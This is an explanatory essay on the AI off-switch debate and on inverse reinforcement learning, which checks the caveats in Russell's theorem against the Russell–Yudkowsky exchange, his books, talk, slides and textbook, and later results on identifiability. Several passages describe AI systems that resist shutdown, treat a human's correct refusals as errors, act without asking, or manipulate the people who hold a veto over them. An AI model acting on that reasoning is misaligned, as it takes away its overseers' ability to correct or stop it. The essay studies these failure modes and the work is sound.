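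Russell replied that an AI could reach such a state only if someone gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except humans wanting paperclips in one of three colours. An assistance game is meant to start from a weak prior that rules out very little, and to narrow it gradually. While the AI has more to learn, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell saw the paperclip case as repeating the familiar point that an AI with a fixed, known goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

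He also questioned the extra option, "do nothing and keep observing." In the off-switch game, this is just another plan, so the robot should announce it and wait for approval unless it is sure what the human will decide. He saw no problem with staying on and watching if that is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask.

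Russell granted that a prior might leave out the exact truth. If it includes something close enough that the human gets 99.9 percent of the utility she could have had, she is probably still far better off than she would be through her own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even though it may still be unsure about a great deal. A result in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates how a robot can remain uncertain after seeing good evidence. If every choice that is best under a person's true goal is also best under some other goal, a robot that watches her make a perfect choice still cannot rule out the other goal.

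MIRI worries that, with the weak prior, every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would end up far from human values, and that maximising the resulting average would destroy everything people care about. Yudkowsky conceded that learning human preferences is likely to be much easier than writing them out by hand. A learning rule that worked could produce an AI that people would never need to switch off. But he argued that such an AI still wouldn't let them switch it off, so its uncertainty would have done nothing to make it accept shutdown. If the rule contained a mistake, the AI wouldn't let anyone correct it.

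Alexander did not side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He said the answer depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's reasoning holds if it could, and Russell's holds otherwise.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot with superfluous features stayed obedient and learned the truth, as Russell would expect of a broad prior. The robot with missing features rebelled when it shouldn't have, as Yudkowsky would expect of a narrow one. But a weighted sum of ten features is far simpler than the real world. Carey doubts the broad prior because nobody can compute with one that covers all possible worlds and all possible values, so engineers will have to use shortcuts, any of which may exclude something that matters.

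The two men also differ over how bad a near miss would be. Russell measures closeness by outcome, but a prior that leaves out a single human concern, such as staying alive, could describe what people want almost correctly and still lead to a terrible world. Russell's figure of 99.9 percent assumes that a small error in the goal has only small effects, and the printed exchange contains no argument for that.

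### Sensible refusals and dangerous ones

A robot that declines to ask is behaving sensibly if its beliefs about the plan, the human and itself are accurate. Examples include the car that ignores a toddler, the assistant that runs legacy code without asking, and a Robbie who books a hotel because Harriet is in surgery and interrupting her would do her more than 8 units of harm. In each case the human is better off on average than if the robot had deferred. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that a machine's remaining open to human correction doesn't guarantee that it benefits people overall, or vice versa.

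A robot with inaccurate beliefs can make the same calculation and do harm. Suppose the hotel's value to Harriet lies between −40 and +60, but Robbie is convinced that it lies between −10 and +90, and Harriet gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. Robbie calculates that deferring is worth about 38.5 and booking is worth 40, so he books. Under the true range, deferring is worth 16.7 and booking is worth 10, so Robbie leaves Harriet 6.7 points worse off even though he exactly followed the rule for maximising her expected utility.

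This case worries Neth, who describes the robot as having a "strange prior". The off-switch approach was attractive because designers didn't have to write down the correct reward function. They could leave the robot uncertain and rely on it to defer. But if people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to get right as the reward function. The problem becomes serious when the plan is irreversible. Neth borrows an example from Russell, in which a machine's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers would go ahead without asking.

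A machine with good values could still have a reason to care about its off switch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a machine that correctly aims at human welfare and treats that goal as settled. It has no reason to harm people, but anyone who might overrule it is still a risk to its goal. It can reduce that risk without hurting anyone, for instance by influencing the few people who can overrule it until their veto is only a formality. Clark accepts that a machine with well-calibrated doubts about its goal would instead defer to a rational human, and that people disagree about how many real systems would treat their goals as settled.

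An observer usually can't tell from a robot's refusal alone whether it knows better or is badly mistaken. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience until the models are better. In their model, a robot that obeys too much does no worse than the human's own orders, while a robot with missing features can do worse.

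## How did books and lectures retell the off-switch result?

Russell knew most of these limits when he wrote *Human Compatible*. He had co-written the paper on obedience two years earlier, and chapter 8 of the book covers cases where Harriet makes mistakes, where she hates interruptions and where Robbie's prior rules out the truth. But the chapter also contains some very strong sentences, and anyone who quotes one alone may omit a condition that appears a paragraph, a page or a whole chapter away.

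### Three versions of one argument

Russell makes the off-switch argument three times in the book. The first is a short passage on pages 175 and 176, in a chapter about his general approach. He argues that a machine that is uncertain about the true objective will defer to humans and let them switch it off, because it reasons that they will do so only if it is doing something wrong. He does not present this last claim as an assumption. On page 177 he adds that humans are not perfectly rational, but he treats this as a difficulty for machines that learn from human choices and does not connect it to the off switch.

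The second version, on page 197, is nearly the same argument, but it qualifies the claim that Harriet knows her own preferences with the parenthesis "or so we assume". The third uses the hotel booking example and has a proof in an endnote. That condition about Harriet's preferences first appears in the second version, so someone who quotes from chapter 7 has little reason to suspect that the result depends on it.

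After the hotel example, Russell writes on page 199 that the same result can be proved "in the general case". The proof replaces the range from −40 to +60 with any probability distribution that Robbie might have, so "general" refers only to Robbie's beliefs. The proof still assumes that Harriet always decides correctly, that asking her carries no penalty, and that there is only one decision to make. A reader who skips the endnote could easily think that the general case drops these assumptions too.

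His statement of the general result is otherwise careful. It applies only if Robbie has some doubt that he is about to do what Harriet would do, so it correctly excludes a Robbie who is unsure how much she would like the hotel but certain that she would book it.

Russell is less precise about a Robbie with no doubts, who "would just go ahead" without consulting Harriet. In the model, such a Robbie has a reason not to ask only if asking has some drawback, which Russell introduces two paragraphs later.

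### "As it should be"

Russell describes the burden of interruptions and the possibility of human error as "obvious elaborations" of the model. If Harriet's time is valuable, Robbie will bother her less when he is nearly certain what she wants. If she is very grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be surprised when he sometimes does things she doesn't like. He also has to be more uncertain before he defers to her if she makes mistakes. Russell's example is an autonomous car that should not let its passenger, a naughty two-year-old, switch it off in the middle of the freeway.

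He ends both passages by saying that this is as it should be. He gets the direction of each effect right, in line with the original paper. But he gives no numbers, and the only unreliable human he describes is a toddler, so a reader will probably picture a robot overruling someone obviously unfit to be in charge. The same rule also leads a confident robot to ignore a competent adult who is wrong 2 percent of the time, as in Neth's version of the hotel. Because he presents the caveat as a sensible feature of the design, it hardly seems to limit the theorem.

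Russell then says, on page 200, that he is confident that the core idea, the connection between deference and uncertainty about human preferences, "will survive these elaborations and complications". He was much less sure on page 189, where he says that the insights survive a certain amount of randomness in human behaviour, but that it is "far from clear" what happens with the complexities of real people. The two passages are compatible if a researcher can be confident about something that nobody has yet worked out. Still, "I am confident" is a hedge like the one *Newsweek* cut from the report on mathematical ability, and without it the sentence is a plain prediction about every future version of the model.

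One fundamental elaboration that is missing is the case where Harriet doesn't yet know her own preferences about some aspect of the world, or hasn't formed them. Russell suggests in an endnote that this is perhaps the next case to consider. It concerns the assumption he had put in parentheses on page 197. None of the chapter's 28 notes cites *Should Robots be Obedient?*, the paper that works out what happens when the human errs and the robot's model is wrong.

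### A paperclip worth 12 cents

Russell expects readers to ask whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring to Harriet if he keeps learning about her. "Yes and yes," Russell answers on page 200. If Robbie's prior gives some probability to her true preferences, however small, he will become both more certain and more right as he learns. Harriet will then never want to switch him off, according to Russell, provided Robbie also has his facts straight. The book's most serious caveat is that if the prior excludes her true preferences, Robbie will become certain of something false.

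Russell's example involves paperclips and staples, whose values to Harriet always add up to $1. A paperclip is really worth 12¢ to her and a staple 88¢, but Robbie is convinced that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢. In an endnote, Robbie offers Harriet four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses to give up 88¢ for 48¢. The trade looks good for her at every value that Robbie considers possible. Even if a paperclip is worth only 25¢, she would be getting a dollar's worth of paperclips for a 75¢ staple. He therefore wrongly concludes that she has made a mistake.

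In his model, people make expensive mistakes much less often than cheap ones. Her refusal cost her 25¢ if a paperclip is worth 25¢ to her, and 50¢ if it is worth 30¢. The cheaper mistake is more likely, so his estimate moves towards 25¢. If he repeats the offer, each refusal moves his estimate closer to 25¢, until he is certain that a paperclip is worth that much, which is more than twice the true value.

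Robbie can explain away Harriet's refusals only because his model allows for human error. That allowance was one of the "obvious elaborations" a few pages earlier, where it made him more sensible. Combined with a prior that is too narrow, it lets him treat her correct answers as mistakes. He could dismiss an attempt to switch him off in the same way. Russell says on page 201 that this Robbie will increasingly resemble "the bad old AI systems with fixed objectives". He won't ask permission or let Harriet turn him off. The stakes are low when the choice is about stationery, but Russell points out that it could be between the length and the quality of a seriously ill Harriet's life.

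Russell spends a page on how hard it is to follow the obvious solution, which is never to rule anything out. Harriet might dislike staples so much that she would pay Robbie to take them away. A prior that allows negative values can handle this. But if she values paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends, no single number describes her preference, so a prior over single numbers excludes it. She may also care about things that Robbie has never considered, such as the colour of the sky. He would have to allow for an unlimited number of unknown concerns, and guess that one of them is the reason whenever her choices make no sense to him.

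On page 202 Russell writes that he knows of "no working examples" of such a robot, though he thinks the general idea fits current thinking about machine learning. Together, the claims in these pages are much weaker than the slogan. A machine defers as long as it is uncertain, and whether its later certainty is safe depends on a prior that, as far as Russell knew, nobody had built into a working robot.

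### Is uncertainty "essential"?

In the chapter's boldest sentence, on page 197, Russell calls a machine's uncertainty about its objective "essential" for people to be able to switch it off, even when it is more intelligent than they are. "Essential" rules out every other design, and the theorem cannot support that because it concerns only one kind of robot in one game.

Five pages later, he concedes that uncertainty "may not be the only way". The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested a simpler way at a conference in 2017, by adding a prohibition to the robot's goal. Its owner could tell it to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch.

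Russell rejects the idea because the robot could obey the letter of the rule by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas, or by zapping anyone who comes near. He compares such rules to tax law, which people have been trying to write without loopholes for thousands of years. He argues that people generally can't write a prohibition that stops a sufficiently intelligent machine from doing something it has an incentive to do, so the best solution is a machine that *wants* to defer.

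This is a good argument against prohibitions, since the robot in Vardi's proposal still has a goal that the switch threatens. It doesn't apply to designs that change the goal itself, such as utility indifference or an AI that seeks shutdown. Russell doesn't discuss those designs here, though they have problems of their own. The chapter therefore supports "essential" only by arguing that one rival would fail, which a reader can't tell from the word on page 197.

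### Proofs about imaginary worlds

Russell gives the warnings that apply most directly to the theorem before he presents it, on pages 184 to 190, where he is unusually frank for a popular book about what mathematical proofs can and cannot guarantee. If the axioms are not true of the real world, he writes on page 186, "you've proved something about an imaginary world". Engineers do this all the time when they assume that beams are perfectly rigid. But he adds that a beam with large forces pushing on both ends behaves differently from one that only carries a load. Even a slight bend increases the sideways forces, which increase the bend, and the structure can collapse. The engineer then has to redo the analysis with a beam that can flex.

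Russell does not say which kind of beam the rational human resembles. The results in the previous section suggest that it depends on how uncertain the robot is. If Robbie is very unsure about the hotel, Harriet can be wrong quite often before he stops asking. But a tiny error rate is enough to make him act without asking when he is nearly certain, much as a slight bend can bring down a compressed beam.

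He also describes the theorem he would eventually like to have. It would start from a machine's components, how they are connected, the learning algorithms inside them and the feedback those algorithms optimise. It would show that, with very high probability, the value of the machine's behaviour to humans is very close to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. This would hold however intelligent the components became. Russell says "very high probability" because a learning machine can always be unlucky. A roulette ball might land on zero forty times in a row by chance, and the machine would reasonably infer that the table was rigged.

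The off-switch theorem is far from a theorem about real machines. It doesn't model components or learning algorithms, and it compares only three options instead of everything a machine could do. It also assumes that the robot's purpose is to serve Harriet. On page 210, Russell says that discussions beginning with "suppose that robot R has purpose P" are fine for building intuition but cannot lead to theorems about real machines. The off-switch argument begins this way, although he doesn't mention it there.

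The book also advises researchers to check that a successful proof of safety does not depend on "unrealistically strong assumptions" or too weak a definition of safety. When a proof fails, they should improve the machine rather than add an assumption that makes the proof work, such as that the machine's code never changes. Even a machine that cannot rewrite its own code might persuade people to do it. A reader who remembers all this ten pages later will interpret the off-switch result correctly, but someone who opens the book at page 197 will not have seen it.

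### "Provably beneficial" on stage

Russell uses the phrase "provably beneficial" most precisely on page 196, where Robbie has learned enough about Harriet's preference between paperclips and staples to act as he would if he knew it exactly. Russell writes that Robbie is "provably beneficial to Harriet under the assumptions stated", and under the further assumption that she plays the game correctly. Elsewhere in the book he uses the phrase for a research goal, and in his lectures he sometimes uses it for something already achieved.

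The best-known lecture is Russell's TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), which had about 1.5 million views on one page that hosts the transcript. He shows a robot with a big red off switch on its back and voices its reasoning. The robot thinks the human might switch it off, but only if it is doing something wrong. It doesn't know what "wrong" is, but it knows that it doesn't want to do it, so it should let the human switch it off. Russell says that, with a suitable use of Greek symbols, "we can actually prove a theorem" that such a robot is provably beneficial to the human. He then tells the audience, "You are provably better off with a machine that's designed in this way".

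In the model, this is true of Harriet. If the robot defers and she vetoes every bad plan, the worst she can get is 0, which is what she would have had without a robot. But some people in the audience would veto good plans and approve bad ones. Russell immediately adds that this is "a very simple example" and only a first step, but that caveat doesn't explain what the theorem assumes.

The robot's monologue includes the assumption about the human. "Only if I'm doing something wrong" is the condition that the human stops only bad plans, but it sounds like something clever the robot has noticed about people. A listener would have to know the paper to recognise it as a premise that might be false. Russell then discusses human failings, noting that people behave badly and that the Go champion Lee Sedol played a losing move without wanting to lose. He presents these failings as a difficulty for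 machines that learn what people want, as he does on page 177 of the book, and never returns to the theorem.

Russell gave the missing condition when he took questions afterwards. The host, Chris Anderson, asked whether designers could hardwire a robot to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell replied. He asked whether Anderson would want a five-year-old on the way to preschool to be able to switch off a self-driving car, and explained that the robot's willingness to accept shutdown depends on how rational the person is. His answer stated the main caveat accurately in plain English and took about half a minute, but he might not have mentioned it if Anderson had asked about something else.

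Russell gave a worse answer to Anderson's other question, which was what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its goals. Russell said that the robot should learn more about human objectives and that "It'll only become more certain as it becomes more correct". The paperclip example in his book, published two years later, contradicts this. Robbie becomes more certain with every refusal and never gets any closer than 25¢. Russell did say that the robot's designers would make it interpret the evidence correctly. That condition makes his answer defensible, but meeting it is most of the problem.

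### Four sets of slides

Russell also put the theorem on slides for several audiences. He showed one set at a workshop in January 2017. A second set from that year was called *Provably Beneficial AI*, a title he used again for a third set in 2019. He lectured from a fourth set in September 2020.

| Slides | What they say about the human beside the theorem | What they call a theorem |
|---|---|---|
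| Russell, January 2017 | She will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes for her true objective | It is in the robot's interest to allow it |
| Russell, 2017 | The same | The same |
| Russell, 2019 | Nothing, though the diagram includes her choice | The robot has a positive incentive to allow it; the robot is provably beneficial |
| Russell, September 2020 | The robot thinks that she will do it only if it is doing something wrong | The robot is provably beneficial |

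The 2017 versions put the premise directly above the conclusion. The January slide also refers specialists to the non-negative value of information, the older result behind the proof. By 2019, the slide no longer includes the premise, and the conclusion has expanded. Russell still lists the ways people are irrational, nasty and inconsistent, but several slides later, under the heading "Real(ish) humans".

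The phrase "provably better off" appears in Russell's 2017 *Provably Beneficial AI* on a slide of its own as a "desired theorem", with a note that researchers should gradually move the theoretical framework towards reality. In his TED talk the same year, he told the audience that he could prove it. He may have had two different theorems in mind, a small one about the off-switch game and a large one about robots in general. A specialist would probably work that out, but someone who heard only the talk would not know that the larger theorem was still unproved.

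In the 2020 lecture, a slide repeats the robot's monologue in a jumble of letters and symbols that looks like mathematics but reads aloud as English, along with the line "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial". This seems to be the joke about Greek symbols from the TED talk. The joke works because the informal argument and the proof have the same structure, but the audience sees something that looks like a proof and contains no assumptions they could check.

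Slides are only prompts, and Russell may have supplied the conditions aloud. But organisers post them online, where people read them without the speaker.

### The sentence in the textbook

The caveats are also missing from a statement of the result in Russell's most technical book, which suggests that they don't disappear only because authors simplify for the public. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, is the field's standard textbook, and more than 1,300 universities use it, according to the biography that accompanies Russell's talk. In the first chapter of the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig say they will show that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective".

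This claim is stronger than anything in *Human Compatible*. That book uses "essential" for only half of the claim, and it says "in the general case" after an example with a named human. Here the subject is "a machine", and the proof is fifteen chapters away.

The proof in chapter 16 uses Robbie, Harriet and the hotel again, and is the same as the one in the endnote to *Human Compatible*. It compares deferring with booking at once, and shows that the two have equal value if and only if Robbie assigns no probability to the hotel being bad for Harriet. This condition concerns the chance that the plan is bad, not uncertainty about her objective. If Robbie thinks the hotel is worth between +10 and +60, the two options tie even though he is uncertain. Deferring beats booking by 20 when he knows the hotel is worth exactly −20. He could get the same result by switching himself off, but the proof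 omits that option. Taken literally, the sentence in chapter 1 is therefore wrong in both directions, even within the hotel example.

Alignment researchers and hobbyists discussed the sentence online. One critic called the "only if" trivially false, since a designer could reward a machine for switching itself off, and thought the technical language made the claim misleading. The critic also complained that both of Russell's books repeatedly suggest that the right kind of uncertainty solves the alignment problem. In the critic's view, that uncertainty does nothing to ensure that a trained system ends up with the intended aim.

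Others defended the sentence by reading it more narrowly. They took chapter 16 to analyse one incentive, which a robot in an assistance game has because the human's choice gives it information. That incentive is positive only if the robot has something to learn. The robot could also have other incentives. For example, it might let its owner press the button because it is certain that she enjoys pressing it. One defender accepted the hotel example as an introduction to the topic but agreed that chapter 1 should not have made it sound like a result about machines in general.

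The defence fairly describes what can be proved. But it replaces "a machine" with "a robot in an assistance game" and "a positive incentive" with "this incentive", which amounts to conceding the criticism of the wording. Russell and Norvig could have made these changes with perhaps ten more words, and their readers know enough logic to follow the more precise claim.

### A more careful version

Russell's wording is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2022), a short open-access chapter. He writes that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to humans "under certain assumptions" about its prior, including which possibilities the prior allows for. The TED talk left out this condition. He also describes an uncertain robot's incentive to let people switch it off as "non-negative" rather than "positive", the word used in the 2019 slides.

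A "non-negative" incentive can be zero, which would leave the robot indifferent. Even this weaker claim requires a human who decides correctly, because an unreliable one can make the incentive negative. Earlier in the chapter, Russell mentions that researchers can extend the basic model to imperfectly rational humans, citing the off-switch paper, but he does not add that the robot sometimes stops deferring in this extension. The next sentence says that the robot will in general "defer to human control actions", which a non-negative incentive does not guarantee.

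The chapter includes a condition that is easy to miss in the other versions. Uncertainty changes a machine's behaviour only if more evidence about the objective might arrive, as in MIRI's argument about fully updated deference. Describing the machine only as "unsure of its goal" is therefore inadequate even in a summary, because the machine must also expect to learn something from the person at the switch.

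Russell still calls uncertainty "crucial" to building provably beneficial systems of arbitrary intelligence. Between 2017 and 2022 he restated the theorem several times, sometimes more strongly and sometimes more weakly, but he kept the larger claim he draws from it.

### Christian and the elbow

Brian Christian, who had no theorem of his own to promote, describes himself as an ambassador for computer science to the general public in an interview about his book *The Alignment Problem*. Wiblin and Harris (2021) published the interview as episode *#92* of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. When Christian talks about machines that are unsure what people want, he immediately turns to the case where the person makes a mistake.

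Christian's example is a driver who reaches for a drink and bumps the button that turns off the autopilot. The driver isn't holding the steering wheel, which is fairly strong evidence of an accident, so the car should probably keep driving. Christian contrasts this with HAL, the computer in the film *2001* that refuses to open the pod bay doors. HAL's disobedience is the usual horror story about AI, but the car would probably be right to disobey. He says the machine has to model people's irrationality, and that deciding what to do when its model of someone's preferences conflicts with that person's behaviour is "not totally simple".

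The example of a driver who knocks a button with an elbow conveys the main lesson of the work on obedience without any mathematics. In one respect it works better than Russell's toddler example. Nobody would give a small child control of a car, so a listener can accept Russell's example and still assume that robots will defer to adults, whereas even a competent driver can hit a button by accident.

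Christian also touches on errors in the machine's instructions. He describes a method in which the machine treats even an explicit reward function only as evidence of what its designer wanted, and checks with her when it meets a situation she may not have considered. That helps if the machine can recognise that the situation is new and consider the right alternative.

The harder case is when the machine's model is wrong and it attributes the error to the person. Christian's car has independent evidence that the driver slipped, because it can detect that nobody is holding the wheel. When Harriet refuses four paperclips for a staple, Robbie concludes that she made a mistake only because her refusal makes no sense under his model.

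## What can be learned about a person's goals from behaviour?

When Harriet refuses to trade a staple for four paperclips, she may value staples more than Robbie had thought possible, or she may have made a mistake. A machine that infers people's goals from their behaviour must constantly choose between such explanations.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main mathematical theory of how to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Researchers have proved much about what behaviour can and cannot reveal, and they knew the most basic limit from the start.

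### Reinforcement learning in reverse

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy, while IRL starts with a person's policy and finds a reward function that would explain it. The learner needs a description of the environment: the situations, or states, a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and the chance that an action takes her from one state to another. It also needs a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. At a rate of 0.9, ten points at the next step are worth nine points now.

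*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the basic method. Russell later wrote *Human Compatible*. The paper first describes every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. In each state, the action the person took must be worth at least as much as any alternative, counting the rewards it leads to later. The paper then gives three algorithms for choosing one of these functions. Two assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy, and the third has only a limited number of recorded sequences of behaviour.

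A huge number of reward functions fit Harriet's behaviour. If the reward is the same everywhere, whether zero or 7, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including hers. A reward function that gives points only for the actions she took also fits. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They propose choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, which give no margin, but they describe it as a heuristic, and Harriet's real preferences may not be the ones that produce the widest margin.

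The true reward function is identifiable if enough data could single it out, but in general no amount of data can. This is the most important caveat about IRL. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to a paper published in 1998, two years before the algorithms, by Russell, who did the most to explain IRL to the public.

### A new bridge

Some of the ambiguity doesn't matter, because doubling all of Harriet's rewards, or adding 7 to each, leaves her preferences unchanged. Other differences between her possible rewards don't show in her behaviour until her circumstances change.

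Suppose Harriet always walks to work through the park, which takes 20 minutes, rather than along the High Street, which takes 30. Robbie considers two reward functions. In the first, she is in a hurry and loses a point for every minute of walking. In the second, she gets 15 points for walking among trees and doesn't care how long it takes. Then the council opens a bridge that cuts the High Street route to 10 minutes.

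| Reward function | Through the park | Along the High Street | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, before the bridge | −20 | −30 | Park |
| Trees, before the bridge | +15 | 0 | Park |
| Hurry, after the bridge | −20 | −10 | High Street |
| Trees, after the bridge | +15 | 0 | Park |

Watching Harriet for ten years before the bridge opened would not have helped Robbie choose between the two explanations, because both predict the same walk every morning. If he plans her route using the wrong one, he will either make her ten minutes late or take her away from the trees.

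Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique. People's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can fail when a government changes its policy. Cao and colleagues draw the same lesson for IRL. A reward function that fits people's observed behaviour is enough to imitate them in their current circumstances, but predicting what they will do in other circumstances may require their true reward function.

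### Driving as well as the driver

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) found a way to get useful behaviour out of IRL without solving the identifiability problem. Their example is highway driving. Both could drive, but neither could have specified how to weigh a safe distance against speed or staying in the middle lane, so they wanted a machine to learn from demonstrations instead.

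The method assumes that the designer can list the features that matter, such as collisions and time spent in each lane, and that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner knows the features but not the weights. It adds up each feature over a drive, counting later moments less, and averages the totals over many drives. A policy's score is the weighted sum of its average totals. If the car's average totals match the driver's, their scores match too, whatever the weights are.

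The algorithm gets there in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list scores nearly as high as the driver, or higher, under any set of weights. A designer can then test the policies and pick one, or have the car choose one at random before each drive, with the odds set so that its average totals are close to the driver's.

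Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is limited, and they state how many demonstrations are always enough. With five features, about 5,300 demonstrations give a 95 percent chance of coming within a tenth of the largest possible total reward, though fewer may be enough in practice.

The method doesn't need to discover what the driver wants. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a commentary on the paper, describes the learned "reward function" as a classifier that tells the expert apart from the policies found so far. At each step, the weights depend on what the car still gets wrong. If it keeps colliding with other cars, avoiding collisions gets a large weight. Once it has learned to avoid them, the next set of weights may emphasise something else. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward.

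The guarantee is also relative to the driver's own performance. It assumes that the driver is trying to maximise a reward, though not necessarily succeeding, so a car that learns from a habitual tailgater may tailgate just as much. If the list of features leaves out part of what the driver cares about, the car's performance can fall short of the driver's by an amount proportional to the largest reward the features miss. That shortfall may be small if the list is nearly complete, but it could be large if the list omits something as important as pedestrians.

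Matching Harriet's past behaviour also doesn't tell a machine whether to send her over the new bridge. A machine that copies her old commute will keep sending her through the park, which is right if she likes trees and wrong if she is in a hurry. It would need to know the reasons for her habits to know when to depart from them.

### Watching in more than one place

One response is to keep watching Harriet after the bridge opens. If she switches to the High Street, the trees explanation becomes less likely. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) extends this idea by letting the learner choose the environments. If the learner can freely change where each action leads, a few experiments reveal as much about the reward function as anyone could learn from behaviour. Real learners rarely have that much control over a person's environment,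 so the paper also studies the case where they must choose from a fixed set of environments.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much information about an agent's goals is missing when the learner sees only one environment. Their noisy agent takes every action some of the time, and better actions more often, according to a known formula. The noise makes its behaviour more informative. If Harriet always takes the park, Robbie learns only that she prefers it. If she takes it on 73 mornings in a hundred, he can calculate from the formula that it is worth about one unit more to her, where the unit depends on how noisy she is.

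Even so, one environment is not enough. Suppose there are five places and two actions in each. The reward function then consists of ten numbers. Behaviour supplies only five, because once Robbie knows how often Harriet takes the first action in a place, he also knows how often she takes the second. The other five numbers, one for each place, are free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values v that a learner cares to assign to the places, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

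> reward = (noise level) × log(how often she takes the action) + v(this place) − (discount rate) × (average v of the next place)

The numbers are free because Robbie can tell how much better one action is than another, but not how much of the difference comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads. Harriet, for example, may go to an evening class because she enjoys it or because she wants the qualification.

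A second set of observations can separate the two explanations. If a patient student and an impatient one have the same reward function, and only the patient one goes to the class, the attraction is probably the qualification. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, is typically enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect choices.

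The theorem also has conditions. The learner must know the environments, the discount rates and the level of noise. The reward function must be the same in both cases, so the comparison fails if the patient student also likes the teacher more. The learner needs enough data to estimate both policies precisely, and small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly alike.

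A follow-up, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives an easily checked condition that is necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward in this way. It also gives conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even when the reward remains ambiguous.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

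That last result suggests that people often don't need to identify the reward function exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, again including Russell, turn this into a general theory in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They ask which reward functions fit each kind of data equally well, and which differences between reward functions would change the result for each use. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result for the intended use.

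One harmless kind is "potential shaping", which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Each place is given a number, which Harriet gains when she arrives and loses when she leaves. With the right adjustment for discounting, these gains and losses cancel over the whole journey, except for a fixed amount that depends on where she started. Her best route therefore stays the same in every environment, with or without a bridge.

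Another kind of ambiguity is harmless only as long as the environment doesn't change. Suppose walking is worth 7 to Harriet, and the bus is equally likely to be early or late. Under one possible reward function, an early bus is worth 10 and a late one 0. Under another, both are worth 5. The bus is worth 5 on average in either case, so Harriet walks, and Robbie can't tell from this which reward function she has. If the company improves the service so that the bus is always early, Harriet will take it if she has the first reward function but still walk if she has the second.

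Skalse and colleagues also point out that this kind of change can alter the reward for impossible events in any way. If an event cannot happen in the environment where the learner observes behaviour, its reward has no effect on that behaviour, so the learner cannot infer that reward from what it observes.

### Harriet and her mirror image

The results so far assume that the learner knows how a person turns preferences into actions. Cao and colleagues study an agent that departs from perfect rationality only through noise, in a way the learner already knows. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which converts those wants into actions and includes her biases, forgetfulness and limited foresight. They then ask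 whether a learner that knows her policy perfectly, and so can predict what she would do in any situation, could work out the two parts.

It couldn't. Here are three accounts of Harriet that all fit her behaviour:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks the best action |
| To do anything except what she does | She always picks the worst action |
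| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards |

Harriet may walk through the park every morning because she likes it and is perfectly rational, or because she hates it and is perfectly anti-rational, reliably doing what is worst for her. More realistic explanations are ambiguous in the same way. If we start with any plausible description of her preferences and biases, then reverse both the preferences and the way she acts on them, the two reversals cancel out and the new description predicts the same behaviour.

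Observing Harriet in more environments would not distinguish her from the mirror-image Harriet, who would also take the same route after the bridge opens and answer every question the same way. The mirror-image Harriet would press Robbie's off switch exactly when his plan was good for her, so if Robbie believed he was dealing with her, he would treat a press as encouragement. The off-switch theorem rules her out by assuming that Harriet is rational and that Robbie knows it.

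Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that if a machine has no information about which reward function is right, then for anything it does, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The mirror-image Harriet seems contrived enough to be ruled out on those grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function.

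A description that reproduces Harriet's behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates it. Each account in the table needs only that program and a few extra lines, such as "assign 1 point to whatever she does, then choose the action with the most points", so all three are among the simplest descriptions. The mirror image of a realistic account adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

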